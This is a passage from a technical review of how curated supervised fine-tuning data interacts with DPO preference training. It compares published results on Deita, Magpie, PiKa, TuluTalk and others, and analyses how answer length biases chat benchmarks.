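| HellaSwag | 80.29 → 85.42 | 5.13 | 81.98 → 84.52 | 2.54 | +2.59 |
| MMLU | 61.90 → 60.66 | −1.24 | 61.04 → 61.44 | 0.40 | −1.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.82 → 67.14 | 7.32 | 43.00 → 57.44 | 14.44 | −7.12 |
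| Average of the last four | 64.94 → 69.86 | 4.92 | 60.93 → 66.36 | 5.43 | −0.51 |

(The last four are multiple-choice tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard. ARC covers school science, HellaSwag everyday situations and TruthfulQA common misconceptions.)

On the two chat tests, DPO helped Zephyr far more than Deita. High scores account for only part of the gap on AlpacaEval. The log-odds gains there are 0.77 for Deita and 1.16 for Zephyr, so DPO roughly doubled Deita's odds of winning and tripled Zephyr's.

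The benefit of DPO depended on the starting model and the test, even though the Leaderboard averages rose by nearly the same amount. On ARC and HellaSwag, where the SFT models started within two points of each other, DPO helped the curated model about twice as much as Zephyr. On TruthfulQA, where Zephyr started 17 points behind, DPO helped Zephyr about twice as much as the curated model. These differences nearly cancel in the average.

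Zephyr's gains therefore exceed Deita's most on the tests where its SFT model lagged furthest behind, but it is doubtful whether that model is the right baseline. Liu and colleagues scored a public checkpoint, found it worse than they expected, and suspected that Zephyr's developers had trained a better one. If Zephyr's DPO run did start from this checkpoint, the gains are real, but the starting model was weak for one trained on 200,000 examples. If the run started from a better checkpoint, the gains are inflated. Zephyr's gain on MT-Bench would equal Deita's only if its true starting score were 7.01, close to Deita's 7.22.

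The preference training differed too. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs at random from Zephyr's 60,000 and made nine passes through them. Zephyr was trained on six times as many distinct pairs, which could account for some of its larger gain.

Results for Tülu 2 13B in the same paper suggest that the starting score matters more than the size of the SFT set. The model was built on Llama 2 and trained on 326,000 SFT examples and 60,000 preference pairs. DPO raised its score from 6.70 to 7.00 on MT-Bench and from 78.9% to 89.5% on AlpacaEval, a gain of 0.82 in log-odds. Both gains are close to Deita's, although the SFT set is 54 times as large. The comparison is rough because the base models differ.

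The Mistral-7B model that Liu and colleagues trained on 10,000 random examples from Deita's own pool would have been a much better control. They didn't run DPO on it, but doing so with the same 10,000 pairs would have removed the doubts about both the checkpoint and the pairs.

### Magpie and PiKa: each set with its own pairs

Later projects had strong models write new examples. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continued with a plausible question, then answered it in a second step. They filtered the results down to 300,000 conversations. For DPO, they sampled five answers to each of 100,000 questions and used a reward model to pick the best and worst answer to each.

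For *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions from the viewpoint of specialists in fields such as medicine and law. They scored several answers to each question with a reward model, then used the best answer for SFT and paired it with the worst for DPO. PiKa has only 30,000 SFT examples and 30,000 preference pairs, but GPT-4o rated its questions much harder than Magpie's, with an average difficulty of 7.4 out of 10 compared with 2.7.

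Both teams fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and used the same baseline data: 208,000 UltraChat conversations, followed by 64,000 preference pairs from the public UltraFeedback set. The table gives raw win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions. The 2024 rows come from Xu and colleagues and the 2025 rows from Yin and colleagues.

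| Year | SFT set | AlpacaEval 2, before and after DPO | Gain | Arena-Hard, before and after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | UltraChat | 5.4 → 17.3 | 11.9 | 3.6 → 14.8 | 11.2 |
| 2024 | Magpie-Pro | 29.5 → 53.5 | 24.1 | 18.9 → 35.7 | 16.8 |
| 2025 | UltraChat | 3.5 → 18.4 | 14.9 | 3.6 → 25.3 | 21.7 |
| 2025 | Magpie-Pro | 28.6 → 36.2 | 7.6 | 23.9 → 33.3 | 9.4 |
| 2025 | PiKa | 30.6 → 41.3 | 10.7 | 33.5 → 43.7 | 10.2 |

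The two teams got opposite results for the same two SFT sets. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain from DPO was 12.2 points larger with Magpie-Pro than with UltraChat in 2024, but 7.3 points smaller in 2025. On Arena-Hard, it was 5.6 points larger with Magpie-Pro in 2024 and 12.3 points smaller in 2025.

On AlpacaEval 2, nearly all of the disagreement is in the Magpie model's score after DPO, which was 53.5% in the first paper and 36.2% in the second. Yin and colleagues used 60,000 Magpie pairs instead of 100,000 and had GPT-4o judge the answers, and either change might be responsible. On Arena-Hard, the Magpie model's final scores nearly agree, and the largest discrepancy is in the UltraFeedback model, which reached 14.8% in one paper and 25.3% in the other. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover both tests.

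The comparison also depends on the scale, because UltraChat's starting win rates are so low that percentage points understate its improvement. In log-odds, Xu and colleagues measured gains of 1.29 for UltraChat and 1.01 for Magpie-Pro on AlpacaEval 2, and Yin and colleagues measured 1.83 and 0.35. The interaction is therefore negative in both papers on this scale. But the length-controlled win rates in the 2024 paper, which rose from 8.3% to 18.4% for UltraChat and from 25.1% to 50.1% for Magpie-Pro, slightly favour Magpie-Pro even in log-odds (0.91 against 1.10). When the opponent is Llama 3 8B Instruct instead of GPT-4 Turbo, the raw gains are almost identical, at 27.2 and 27.4 points. The comparison can't settle whether DPO did more for one model than for the other, because the sign of the interaction changes so easily.

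A more basic problem is that each SFT model was trained on preference pairs from its own family. The figures compare two sets of preference pairs as well as two starting points, so they don't strictly measure an interaction. Separating the two effects would have required training the UltraChat model on Magpie's pairs and the Magpie model on UltraFeedback's.

Magpie allows a closer comparison because Xu and colleagues applied the same recipe to two versions of Llama 3 Instruct. The 8-billion-parameter version generated the Magpie-Air data, and the 70-billion-parameter version generated Magpie-Pro. On Arena-Hard, the model trained on Magpie-Pro led by 4 points after SFT (18.9% to 14.9%) but trailed by 0.2 after DPO (35.7% to 35.9%). On AlpacaEval 2, its lead shrank from 5.5 points to 3.1, although with length control it grew from 2.4 to 4.6.

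The rankings after DPO are more consistent than the gains from it. In both papers, Magpie-Pro finished well ahead of UltraChat on both tests. In the 2025 paper, PiKa ranked first, Magpie-Pro second and UltraChat third, both before and after DPO.

Xu and colleagues also stress that Magpie-Pro with SFT alone beat UltraChat with SFT and DPO, by 29.5% to 17.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues confirmed this on AlpacaEval 2 but not on Arena-Hard, where Magpie-Pro with SFT alone was slightly behind (23.9% to 25.3%). Even the AlpacaEval 2 result doesn't show that good examples make preference training unnecessary, because creating the examples already did part of what preference training does. Magpie's answers come from Llama 3 Instruct, which had already been through preference optimisation, so they reflect some of its effects. PiKa likewise used a reward model to discard weaker answers before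 SFT began.

### The same pairs for every model

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled of these tests in *Fixing It in Post*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three SFT sets with identical settings, then trained each model for one pass on the same published Tülu 3 preference pairs.

The first SFT set was Tülu 3's own, with 939,000 examples, mostly single questions and many about mathematics or code. The second was SmolTalk, with 1.04 million examples, mostly conversations of several turns. The third, TuluTalk, was a selection of 808,000 from both. To make it, Djuhera and colleagues scored every prompt and answer automatically and kept the best. In a trial on about a tenth of the data, this quality filter alone cut the share of information-seeking questions to 12%, from 25% in Tülu and 20% in SmolTalk, and performance on code suffered. They therefore added back slightly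 lower-scoring examples from the kinds of task the filter had thinned out.

| SFT set | Average of 14 tests after SFT | After SFT and DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 50.32 | 51.89 | 1.57 |
| SmolTalk | 51.38 | 52.96 | 1.58 |
| TuluTalk | 51.62 | 53.08 | 1.46 |

The interaction is −0.11 with Tulu as the comparison and −0.12 with SmolTalk. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the benefit of curation carries over to DPO, and the averages support this. They report no error bars, but these interactions are far too small to distinguish from zero. HumanEval has so few problems that it alone would give the average interaction a standard error of more than half a point if its four scores were independent.

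The results for individual tests vary much more.

| Area | Test | Gain, Tulu | Gain, SmolTalk | Gain, TuluTalk | Interaction with Tulu | Interaction with SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | −0.81 | 0.42 | −1.33 | −0.52 | −1.75 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 1.02 | 0.82 | 1.15 | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Knowledge | GPQA | 1.51 | 1.92 | −0.59 | −2.10 | −2.51 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 9.87 | 6.71 | 8.51 | −1.36 | +1.80 |
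| Reasoning | ARC | 3.24 | 2.08 | 3.33 | +0.09 | +1.25 |
| Reasoning | BBH | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.41 | −0.27 | +0.41 |
| Reasoning | MuSR | −2.25 | 0.66 | −1.60 | +0.65 | −2.26 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | 4.61 | 4.84 | 5.66 | +1.05 | +0.82 |
| Common sense | WinoGrande | −1.90 | −0.24 | −0.21 | +1.69 | +0.03 |
| Instructions | IFEval | 6.42 | 4.65 | 6.67 | +0.25 | +2.02 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | −4.92 | 0.99 | −0.09 | +4.83 | −1.08 |
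| Mathematics | MATH | 8.54 | 2.19 | 1.56 | −6.98 | −0.63 |
| Code | HumanEval | −2.44 | −0.36 | −0.83 | +1.61 | −0.47 |
| Code | HumanEval+ | −2.61 | −3.66 | −3.23 | −0.62 | +0.43 |

The effect of DPO varied much more by test than by SFT set. All three models improved by 7 to 10 points on TruthfulQA and by 5 to 7 on IFEval, but got worse at code. The differences between SFT sets were mostly a point or two, and in each comparison eight of the interactions were positive and six were negative.

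Both exceptions are in mathematics and involve Tulu. DPO raised the Tulu model's score on MATH from 12.3 to 20.9 but lowered its score on GSM8K from 74.4 to 69.5, which is strange because the two tests measure related skills. A program has to find the model's final answer in the text, so a change in how the model writes that answer might explain the difference, but Djuhera and colleagues don't investigate this. Leaving out MATH changes the average interaction with Tulu from negative (−0.11) to positive (+0.42).

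Even this experiment provides little evidence about small curated sets. TuluTalk has 800 times as many examples as LIMA, and the two datasets it was compared with are also curated (Tülu 3's developers started from 23 million candidate prompts). The three models also scored within 1.3 points of each other before DPO. Even if each extra point before DPO reduced the gain from DPO by a third of a point, the gains would differ by less than half a point, which would probably be undetectable.

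The natural uncurated comparison would be Tulu and SmolTalk combined, which has nearly two million examples. Djuhera and colleagues trained a model on this combined set, and it averaged 50.74 after SFT, but they report no DPO result for it. The shared preference pairs may also suit one model better than the others. Some of the answers came from a model fine-tuned on Tulu, so they probably resemble the Tulu model's own writing most closely.

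### 2,800 expert answers among millions

Small curated sets can also be added to a large SFT mixture. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, using material on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven scholars spent about a year preparing 2,782 SFT examples and 5,386 preference pairs. The model was a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with extra pretraining in Arabic and English. Its training data, including the new material, came to about 2.94 million SFT examples and 195,000 preference pairs, so the scholars contributed about one SFT example in a thousand.

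Sencar and colleagues trained three models, each with both SFT and DPO. The first used the standard data, the second added the scholars' examples, and the third added both their examples and their pairs. The paper calls the second model "SFT-Only" because only its SFT data included new material. The three senior scholars then compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each answer.

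| First model | Second model | First better | Second better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | Curated examples added | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Standard data | Curated examples and pairs added | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Curated examples added | Curated examples and pairs added | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The first row is good evidence about final scores. The two models had identical DPO stages, and the benefit of fewer than 3,000 curated examples remained after training on about 190,000 preference pairs on other subjects. The row doesn't show how much each model gained from DPO, because Sencar and colleagues did not test the models between SFT and DPO. The judges had also helped to write the principles behind the data, and the curated model's answers were more than twice as long as the standard model's, a problem the next section discusses.

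Sencar and colleagues call the result in the third row statistically inconclusive (p = 0.166). This comparison measures what the scholars' pairs added to an existing DPO stage, not what DPO as a whole added to curated SFT. The judges barely agreed on it. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and a quarter of the prompts produced no majority verdict. A test this noisy could easily miss a modest improvement, so the result doesn't show that the pairs were useless.

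The makeup of the pairs is a reason to expect only a modest benefit from DPO. In 91% of the pairs, an expert wrote the chosen answer, and the prompts come from the SFT set, so the model had already seen most of the chosen answers during SFT. Only the rejected answers, which Pan and colleagues found to matter less, were new.

Sencar and colleagues could have measured the interaction by training one more model, with the scholars' preference pairs added but not their SFT examples. They could then have checked whether the pairs helped more when SFT had not already covered the same material.

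### GPT-2 after three and nine epochs

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) varied the amount and method of SFT but kept the data the same. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

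| Starting point for DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT for three epochs | 89.24% | 89.77% | 0.53 |
| SFT for nine epochs | 89.87% | 90.05% | 0.18 |
| SFT with LoRA | 87.70% | 88.48% | 0.78 |

LoRA trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model frozen. (The 89.24% comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, so the gain of 0.53 assumes that the two three-epoch runs were alike.)

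The weaker SFT models gained more but still finished behind, so in this experiment the stronger models had both a better start and less room for improvement. However, the differences are tiny. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and reported the best epoch on the same 40,430 questions they had used to choose it. One accuracy score on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.15 points, nearly as large as the gain of 0.18. Feng and Yang rightly describe the differences without calling them significant.

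The task also makes a small gain almost inevitable, because with only two possible answers, marking "yes" as right and "no" as wrong adds no information to the SFT example "yes". GPT-2 reached 89.46% with DPO alone, which would be very unlikely if the comparisons contained different information from the examples. The loss that Feng and Yang print also omits the reference model, so their version of DPO starts from the SFT model but has no term that keeps the trained model close to it.

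Their second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, scored by how many short strings of characters the continuation shares with the original. Training on 131 sonnets gave a score of 41.75, which DPO raised to 41.94. Training on half of them gave 41.46, which DPO raised to 41.74 using pairs from the other half. The pattern is the same, but these differences are about as large as the variation between random seeds.

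### How much of the lead survives DPO?

The next table shows the comparisons. The change in each lead after DPO measures the interaction between curation and DPO, or approximates it where the preference pairs also differ.

| Better start | Weaker start | Test | Lead after SFT | Lead after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deita | Zephyr | MT-Bench | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| Deita | Zephyr | AlpacaEval | 5.66 | −0.54 |
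| Deita | Zephyr | Leaderboard average | 4.01 | 3.50 |
| Magpie-Pro | UltraChat | AlpacaEval 2 (2024) | 24.0 | 36.2 |
| Magpie-Pro | UltraChat | AlpacaEval 2 (2025) | 25.1 | 17.8 |
| PiKa | UltraChat | AlpacaEval 2 (2025) | 27.1 | 22.9 |
| PiKa | Magpie-Pro | AlpacaEval 2 (2025) | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| TuluTalk | Tulu | Average of 14 tests | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| TuluTalk | SmolTalk | Average of 14 tests | 0.24 | 0.12 |
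| GPT-2, nine epochs | GPT-2, three epochs | Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2, all weights | GPT-2, LoRA | Accuracy | 2.17 | 1.57 |

The lead shrank in nine of the eleven rows and reversed in only one, where Deita ended up half a point behind. The rows are not independent, because several share a model.

The measured lead would shrink somewhat even if DPO helped both models equally. If bad luck on the test lowers a model's score before DPO, it raises the measured gain by the same amount. The model that scores higher after SFT is somewhat more likely to have been lucky, and it may not be as lucky on the second test. This effect could explain all of the change between TuluTalk and SmolTalk, where the lead was only a quarter of a point, but it is much too small to explain why Deita lost nearly all of its lead on MT-Bench.

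The Deita rows all involve the same four models, so their results can be compared across tests. After DPO, Deita lost almost its whole lead on the chat tests but kept most of it on the Leaderboard average. We would expect this if SFT and DPO both teach a style that chat judges like. The evidence is weak, though, because the doubtful Zephyr checkpoint affects every row and the Leaderboard average averages out large differences in both directions.

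### What would a clean test of 1,000 examples need?

The smallest SFT set that stands alone in these comparisons is Deita's, with 6,000 examples. A fair test of a set the size of LIMA would start from one pool of data and one base model, and train four SFT models:

1. 1,000 curated examples from the pool, for 15 epochs.
2. 1,000 random examples from the pool, for 15 epochs.
3. 15,000 random examples, for one epoch.
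4. The whole pool.

The first two differ only in how their data was selected. The second and third use the same number of updates, so comparing them separates the effect of repetition from that of variety. The fourth shows what the rest of the data adds.

The experimenters would choose every SFT checkpoint by the same rule, test it, and start DPO from that checkpoint, which avoids the uncertainty over Zephyr. They would run DPO twice from each checkpoint, once on a single public set of pairs and once on pairs sampled from each model's own answers, with the same prompts, number of pairs and reward model as the judge. Each run would need several values of $\beta$, since a model with a narrow range of answers moves less at a given setting. A control would continue SFT on the chosen answers alone. If that raised the scores as much as DPO did, the benefit came from training on more good answers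 and not from the comparisons.

The tests should include at least one with checkable answers and one for safety, where LIMA's 13 refusals left plenty to improve. They also need to be large. With scores like those in the invented IFEval table at the start, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points would need about 2,600 questions, nearly five times as many as IFEval has. (This treats the four scores as independent, so question-by-question comparisons would need fewer.)

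The experimenters would also have to repeat the training. If each of the four scores had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, training each model once would give the interaction a standard error of 2 points from this variation alone. Training each model five times would reduce it to 0.9 points.

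## How much of the gain from either stage is longer answers?

Judges tend to favour longer answers, and both curated examples and DPO often make a model's answers longer. If both stages raise chat scores this way, their gains overlap, because DPO has less length to add when a curated model's answers are already long. This overlap has little to do with quality. Length explains only part of the gain from each stage, but correcting for it can change whether curation appears to increase or reduce the benefit of DPO.

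### How length control works

For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues model the chance that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for each model's general quality, $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ terms for how much that difficulty affects each model. The middle term is the effect of length, which depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of such differences. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, extra words matter less as the gap grows. Dropping the length term and averaging the resulting predictions gives the length-controlled win rate.

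Under this formula, length alone can also produce a negative interaction. In an invented example, four models are exactly as good as a baseline that averages 2,000 characters per answer, $s$ is 1,000 and $\phi$ is 1. An uncurated SFT model with 900-character answers wins 31% of comparisons, and a curated one with 1,500-character answers wins 39%. DPO then brings both to 2,000 characters and 50%. The gains are 19 and 11 points, so the interaction is −8, although both stages changed only answer length. Length control would put all four scores at 50%.

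Correcting for answer length changes the scores of real models considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, losing its 19-point lead over GPT-4. The open models that dropped the most places in the ranking had generally been trained with RLHF.

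Some of the effect of length remains after the correction. Asking the same GPT-4 version for as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate by 7.4 points and its length-controlled win rate by 3.6. Part of the remaining gain may be a real improvement, since detail can be useful. The method assumes that the fair comparison is always between answers of equal length, and it does not correct for other features of style, such as lists.

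### The 1,000 longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested length as a rule for choosing SFT data in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 15 epochs on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They trained comparison models on LIMA, on all of Alpaca, and on AlpaGasus-1k, the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had scored highest. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 1,030 instructions from five test sets, with each pair presented in both orders.

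| Rival's training set | Longest-1,000 model better | Tie | Rival better | Rival's average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 212 |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 100 |
| All of Alpaca | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% | 86 |

The results were similar with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. ChatGPT had scored most of the long examples 3.5 out of 5, so AlpaGasus's filter would have rejected them.

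The longest-1,000 model's answers averaged 225 tokens, so length can't explain much of its win over LIMA. On Llama 2 13B, however, LIMA won by 44.3% to 36.2%. The longest-1,000 model's answers were more than twice as long as those of the other two models it beat, and Zhao and colleagues ran several checks on whether length was why it won.

The most informative check used prompts to make the answers similar in length, with Mistral 7B as the base model. The prompts asked the rival models for a set number of paragraphs and, in the AlpaGasus comparison, asked the longest-1,000 model for as few words as possible. Counting a tie as half a win, the longest-1,000 model's win rate fell from 76% to 57% against AlpaGasus-1k and from 85% to 67% against full Alpaca. Matching lengths therefore removed about three-quarters of its lead over an even split against AlpaGasus-1k and about half against full Alpaca.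 Asking for so few words may have made its answers worse, which would exaggerate the drop against AlpaGasus-1k.

The other checks are weaker:

- On Llama 2 7B, they stopped the rivals from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The longest-1,000 model still won easily, but forcing a model to continue after it would have stopped tests padding more than it tests fuller answers.
- For a variant of the model, they doubled the limit on answer length to 4,096 tokens. Average length rose by more than a third and the AlpacaEval win rate hardly moved. Only answers that had already hit the old limit could change, and a 7-billion-parameter model that runs on for that long is often repeating itself.
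- People told to ignore length preferred the longest-1,000 model to the full Alpaca model in 71% of 425 judgements. This study did not include LIMA or AlpaGasus.

Zhao and colleagues call their analyses conclusive evidence that the judges' length bias is not behind the results. The matched-length figures support a weaker claim, that the bias is not the whole explanation. On four multiple-choice tests, where a longer answer earns nothing, the longest-1,000 model averaged 54.1, compared with 54.4 for AlpaGasus-1k and 55.9 for LIMA. (They left out HellaSwag because some of its questions also appear in LIMA's wikiHow examples.)

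Rewriting the 1,000 long answers gave better evidence that something besides length matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo criticised and rewrote them, and a Llama 2 7B model trained on the new versions scored 6.00% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 3.16% with the originals, while its answers became slightly shorter. The rewriting prompt included suggestions to add bullet points and adjust the level of detail, so part of this gain may still be style.

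The model trained on the rewritten set also beat Llama 2 7B Chat, which scored 4.96% after training on about 3 million preference pairs. But its answers were about 17% longer than the chat model's, and Zhao and colleagues give no length-controlled win rates, so the result is poor evidence that good examples can replace preference training.

### Length helps most in a poor pool

Liu and colleagues compared Deita's quality scorer with a baseline that chose the 6,000 longest answers. The baseline did almost as well as the scorer in their weaker data pool. In their stronger pool, it scored only 5.94 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection and 6.19 for the scorer.

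The likely reason is that a length rule removes very short answers, which are common in poor pools. Selecting the answers to which the base model assigned the lowest probability scored just 1.89 in the weaker pool, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the shortness of those answers. Selecting for long instructions rather than long answers scored 4.00 in the same pool, well below random selection.

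Head-to-head comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of training on longer answers. In three pools tested by Zhao and colleagues, models trained on the 1,000 longest answers scored only 0.12 to 0.24 points higher on MT-Bench than models trained on a random 1,000. Yet in one of those pools, PaLM 2 preferred the longest-1,000 model's answers in 84% of comparisons and the random-1,000 model's in 5%.

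### Why DPO makes answers longer

In the Tülu 2 report, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues measured answer length before and after DPO at three model sizes.

| Model size | Average answer (characters) | Change in length | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,248 → 1,437 | +15% | 73.9% → 85.1% | 6.30 → 6.27 |
| 13B | 1,034 → 1,414 | +37% | 78.9% → 89.5% | 6.70 → 7.00 |
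| 70B | 1,011 → 1,414 | +40% | 86.6% → 95.1% | 7.49 → 7.89 |

The 7B model gained 11 points on the older AlpacaEval, which uses text-davinci-003 as the baseline, and nothing on MT-Bench, so at least one of the tests is a poor guide to its overall quality. A 15% increase in length seems too small to explain the 11 points alone. Zephyr, whose DPO recipe Ivison and colleagues followed, averaged 2,721 characters, so the preference data does not alone determine the final length. The base model and the SFT data differed, and either could account for the difference in length.

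Training can amplify a slight preference for longer answers in the data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues in which chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked then, but its answers kept getting longer.

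They explain this through DPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio. This reward had little or no correlation with length within the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers sampled from the trained models. Knowing that the preference pairs have only a small length bias is therefore not enough to predict how long the trained model's answers will be.

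To counter the effect, Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ from the reward for each token, which changes the DPO loss to

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_c}{q_c} - \beta\log\frac{p_r}{q_r} + \alpha(\ell_c - \ell_r)\right)$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and a chosen answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the added term is 0.5. The pair's initial weight in the update then drops from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Pairs in which the shorter answer won therefore count for more.

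This method, R-DPO, made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate at the same $\beta$, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. When Park and colleagues compared models whose answers were equally long, a strongly optimised R-DPO model beat a weakly optimised DPO model by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. So preference training can do more than lengthen answers, at least for a small model on these two tasks.

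### Does removing the length bias leave only quality?

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it often does not. One approach is to balance the data by length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the pairs by whether the chosen answer is longer and samples evenly from both groups, so that the reward models used for selection do not simply learn to favour length.

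Changing the loss to limit length has had mixed results. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), R-DPO and a simple length penalty shortened answers only a little over repeated rounds of DPO. In *BA-DPO* (2026), R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but left a slight preference for shorter answers. For the 8-billion-parameter models in that study, the judge scored methods higher the longer their answers were, so its scores of 6.5 for DPO and 6.1 for the paper's own, more concise method don't establish which gave better answers.

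Training can also exploit a shortcut other than length. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined preference pairs in which one model wrote the chosen answers and another wrote the rejected ones. In one set, the chosen and rejected answers differed little in length, but DPO still gave poor results. Features such as bold text and hash marks made the two models' answers easy to tell apart, so DPO could separate them without learning which was better.

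Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give a stronger demonstration in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They used reinforcement learning with a reward model and added a penalty for length. Answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty, across four random seeds. They then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference training and found that none had enough reported evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than shifting it.

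Not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared concise and wordy versions of correct answers to mathematics questions. An older reward model scored the wordy versions higher, while some of the best current ones scored them lower. If one of the newer models labelled the preference pairs, DPO might shorten the answers of a model fine-tuned on long examples. A judge that gives longer answers higher scores would then record a smaller gain.

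### Which comparisons can be trusted?

The comparisons of curated SFT followed by DPO differ widely in how far length could distort them.

| Comparison | Measure | Risk of distortion by length |
|---|---|---|
| Deita and Zephyr | MT-Bench and AlpacaEval | High |
| Deita and Zephyr | Multiple-choice average | Low |
| Magpie-Pro and UltraChat (2024) | AlpacaEval 2, raw | High |
| Magpie-Pro and UltraChat (2024) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Moderate |
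| PiKa, Magpie-Pro and UltraChat (2025) | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, raw | High |
| TuluTalk, Tulu and SmolTalk | 14 automatically scored tests | Low |
| Islamic scholars' examples | Experts' preferences | High |
| GPT-2 on duplicate questions | Accuracy | None |

There is a high risk that the gain from the scholars' examples reflects length, because the curated model's answers were more than twice as long as the standard model's. The experts may have valued the extra content, but the win rates cannot separate that from a preference for longer answers.

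In Magpie, correcting for answer length reversed the sign of the interaction relative to UltraChat on AlpacaEval 2, from −0.28 to +0.19 in log-odds. The correction removed nearly a third of DPO's gain after UltraChat and none of the gain after Magpie-Pro, as we would expect if DPO mainly lengthened the answers of the model that started with shorter ones. Each model still had its own preference pairs, so neither interaction figure isolates the effect of the SFT data.

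All the large negative interactions in the overall scores come from judged chat tests without length control. The interaction is only −0.51 points on the multiple-choice average for Deita and Zephyr, and about −0.1 on the 14-test average for TuluTalk. Length may not be the only reason for this difference, because chat tests also reward other kinds of style that both stages can teach. But the evidence that DPO adds much less after training on curated examples comes mainly from the scores that length is most likely to distort.

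## What can preference pairs teach that good examples cannot?

The contrast between chosen and rejected answers can improve a model that would get worse by imitating the chosen ones, provided a weaker model writes the rejected answers. If the model in training writes them instead, preference training mostly just supplies more good answers, and a better SFT set could largely replace it.

In their 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta's developers say they stopped collecting SFT examples at 27,540. They had checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones. They then moved their annotation effort to comparisons and collected more than a million. They also argued that people can judge between two answers they could not have written themselves. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that comparisons help most where it is easier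 to recognise a better answer than to list everything a good one needs, as in open-ended writing. Meta's check was informal, though, and showed only that more examples from the same source would add little. Answers from stronger models might still have helped.

### Learning from two weaker answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that DPO can improve a model as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, even if the model already writes answers as good as the chosen one. SFT on the same chosen answer would do nothing or do harm.

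In a toy experiment, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its answers. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs gave 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left the number almost unchanged. The model had learned to add headings rather than to write three, and none of the pairs included an answer with too many.

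The result also held for general quality. Geng and colleagues kept only the answers in the UltraFeedback preference set that came from models clearly weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the checkpoint on which the Tülu 3 developers ran DPO. One small model wrote all the chosen answers to about 265,000 prompts, and an even smaller one wrote all the rejected answers. No judge checked which answer in each pair was better. The averages below cover 11 tests.

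| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | | 57.2 |
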